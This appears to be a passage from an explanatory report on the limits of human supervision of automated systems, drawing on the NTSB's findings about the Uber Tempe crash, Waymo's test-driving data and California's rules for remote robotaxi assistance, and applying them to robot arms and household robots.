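The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor an automated system less carefully than they should, usually because it rarely fails. It also criticised Uber for doing too little about this known risk. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, and the remaining operator sometimes had to look away from the road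 to record events on a tablet. Supervisors had video of the operators but rarely reviewed it.

### Long watches for rare events

A person can miss an error while looking straight at it, because attention fades over a long watch. They can also stop looking because nothing has gone wrong for hours. The Tempe crash is an example of the second. The camera showed where the driver was looking, and investigators found no evidence of fatigue, so we can't learn much from the crash about what would have happened if she had tried to watch the road for the whole trip.

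According to the NTSB, people are worse at detecting an automated system's failures when those failures are rare. It concludes that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation, citing evidence from simulated industrial control, air traffic control, aircraft accidents and the grounding of a passenger ship. The report doesn't quantify the effect, and it can't be estimated from the accidents because investigators rarely hear about the watches on which an operator noticed the problem in time. The report also says complacency is lower in simple tasks, so the effect may vary widely between jobs.

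Test drivers could plausibly perform better or worse than such findings suggest. As with planted faults, frequent failures in a laboratory experiment can exaggerate how well supervisors perform. Waymo's drivers had 46 actual or potential contacts in 6.1 million miles, or one every 133,000 miles. At an assumed average of 25 miles per hour, that is one every 5,300 hours or so, more than two and a half years of full-time work.

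But a test driver has more to keep them alert than someone watching a dial. By the estimate above, Waymo's cars disengaged at least once about every nine hours on average, and the road changes constantly. The driver is also in the car and could be hurt. The high share of crossing and turning collisions that Waymo's drivers prevented suggests that experienced, closely managed drivers can stay attentive enough to catch many dangers they can see coming. That share doesn't measure how often they were inattentive while nothing was happening.

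Dangerous moments are rare, which also makes it hard to test a supervisor by distance driven. California's new rules require at least 50,000 miles of testing with a driver before a company can test a light vehicle without one. At Waymo's 2019 rate, there is about a 69% chance that no contact would occur or need preventing in that distance, in which case the drivers' ability to prevent one would go untested.

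After the crash, Uber went back to two operators per car and limited time in the driver's seat to 4 hours per shift. It also installed a camera system that alerts the driver and sends a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds. The system addresses what happened in Tempe, but it would not detect a driver who faces the road while thinking about something else.

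### Remote help for robotaxis

Many robotaxis now carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, but California can still order a company to put a test driver or support worker back in its cars. Under the California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the January draft of the new rules, a test driver must sit where they can drive and be ready to take over immediately. A monitor in another seat, with no wheel or pedals in reach, can at most stop the car.

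The rules distinguish two kinds of remote worker, both of whom must be able to immobilise the car. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. A remote assistant gives the car information, advice or a new goal when it meets a situation it can't handle, such as a blocked street, but the car does the driving. A remote assistant therefore works like the person who answers requests in a robot-gated system, and is just as unlikely to be alerted when the car makes an error with high confidence.

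Requests can also arrive all at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, traffic lights went out and Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, the California State Assembly paper reports. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

Since July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. That helps when a parked robotaxi is blocking a fire engine, but it is far too slow to prevent a collision. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift. Remote drivers of lighter vehicles have no such limit, though long shifts would tire them too. The rules also accept foreign driving licences, so companies can employ remote staff abroad, but the longer connection to the vehicle may add delay.

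The new reports won't show how often robotaxis depend on this help. A stopped car counts as immobilised only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely. If a remote assistant gets it going again with advice, the company doesn't have to report an immobilisation. Fewer reported immobilisations could therefore mean that the cars drive better on their own or that assistants are helping them more.

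### From cars to robot arms and homes

The reaction times of under a second in California depended on the car detecting its own fault, so they don't apply to a robot arm that makes an error without raising an alert. An arm can also do damage while its operator looks away. At 25 centimetres per second, it travels 1.25 metres in the 5 seconds that the Tempe driver looked down, which is far enough to carry a mug across a table and tip it over a laptop.

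Stopping is usually safer for a robot arm than for a car, unless the arm is holding something hot or pressing on someone. A car that stops suddenly may be hit from behind, and Waymo's cars were hit this way even when stopping normally.

The share of contacts that Waymo's drivers prevented doesn't apply to robot arms. Most of those contacts began with another road user's mistake, and people can often see a car about to pull out. Harm from a robot arm comes mostly from the arm's own errors, some of which are much harder to see. Waymo's drivers had also spent years driving before they supervised a car. Few people have comparable practice moving a robot arm, so they may recover more slowly and clumsily after a takeover.

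The test-driving data applies even less to household robots. Uber's drivers were trained, paid to watch, and told to keep their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake, yet one of them still watched a video. Someone who buys a robot to load the dishwasher expects to do something else while it works, and may be in another room. Dixit and colleagues cite a study in which people braked about 0.27 seconds later in their own cars than in test vehicles, but an owner who has to walk back to the kitchen would be delayed much longer.
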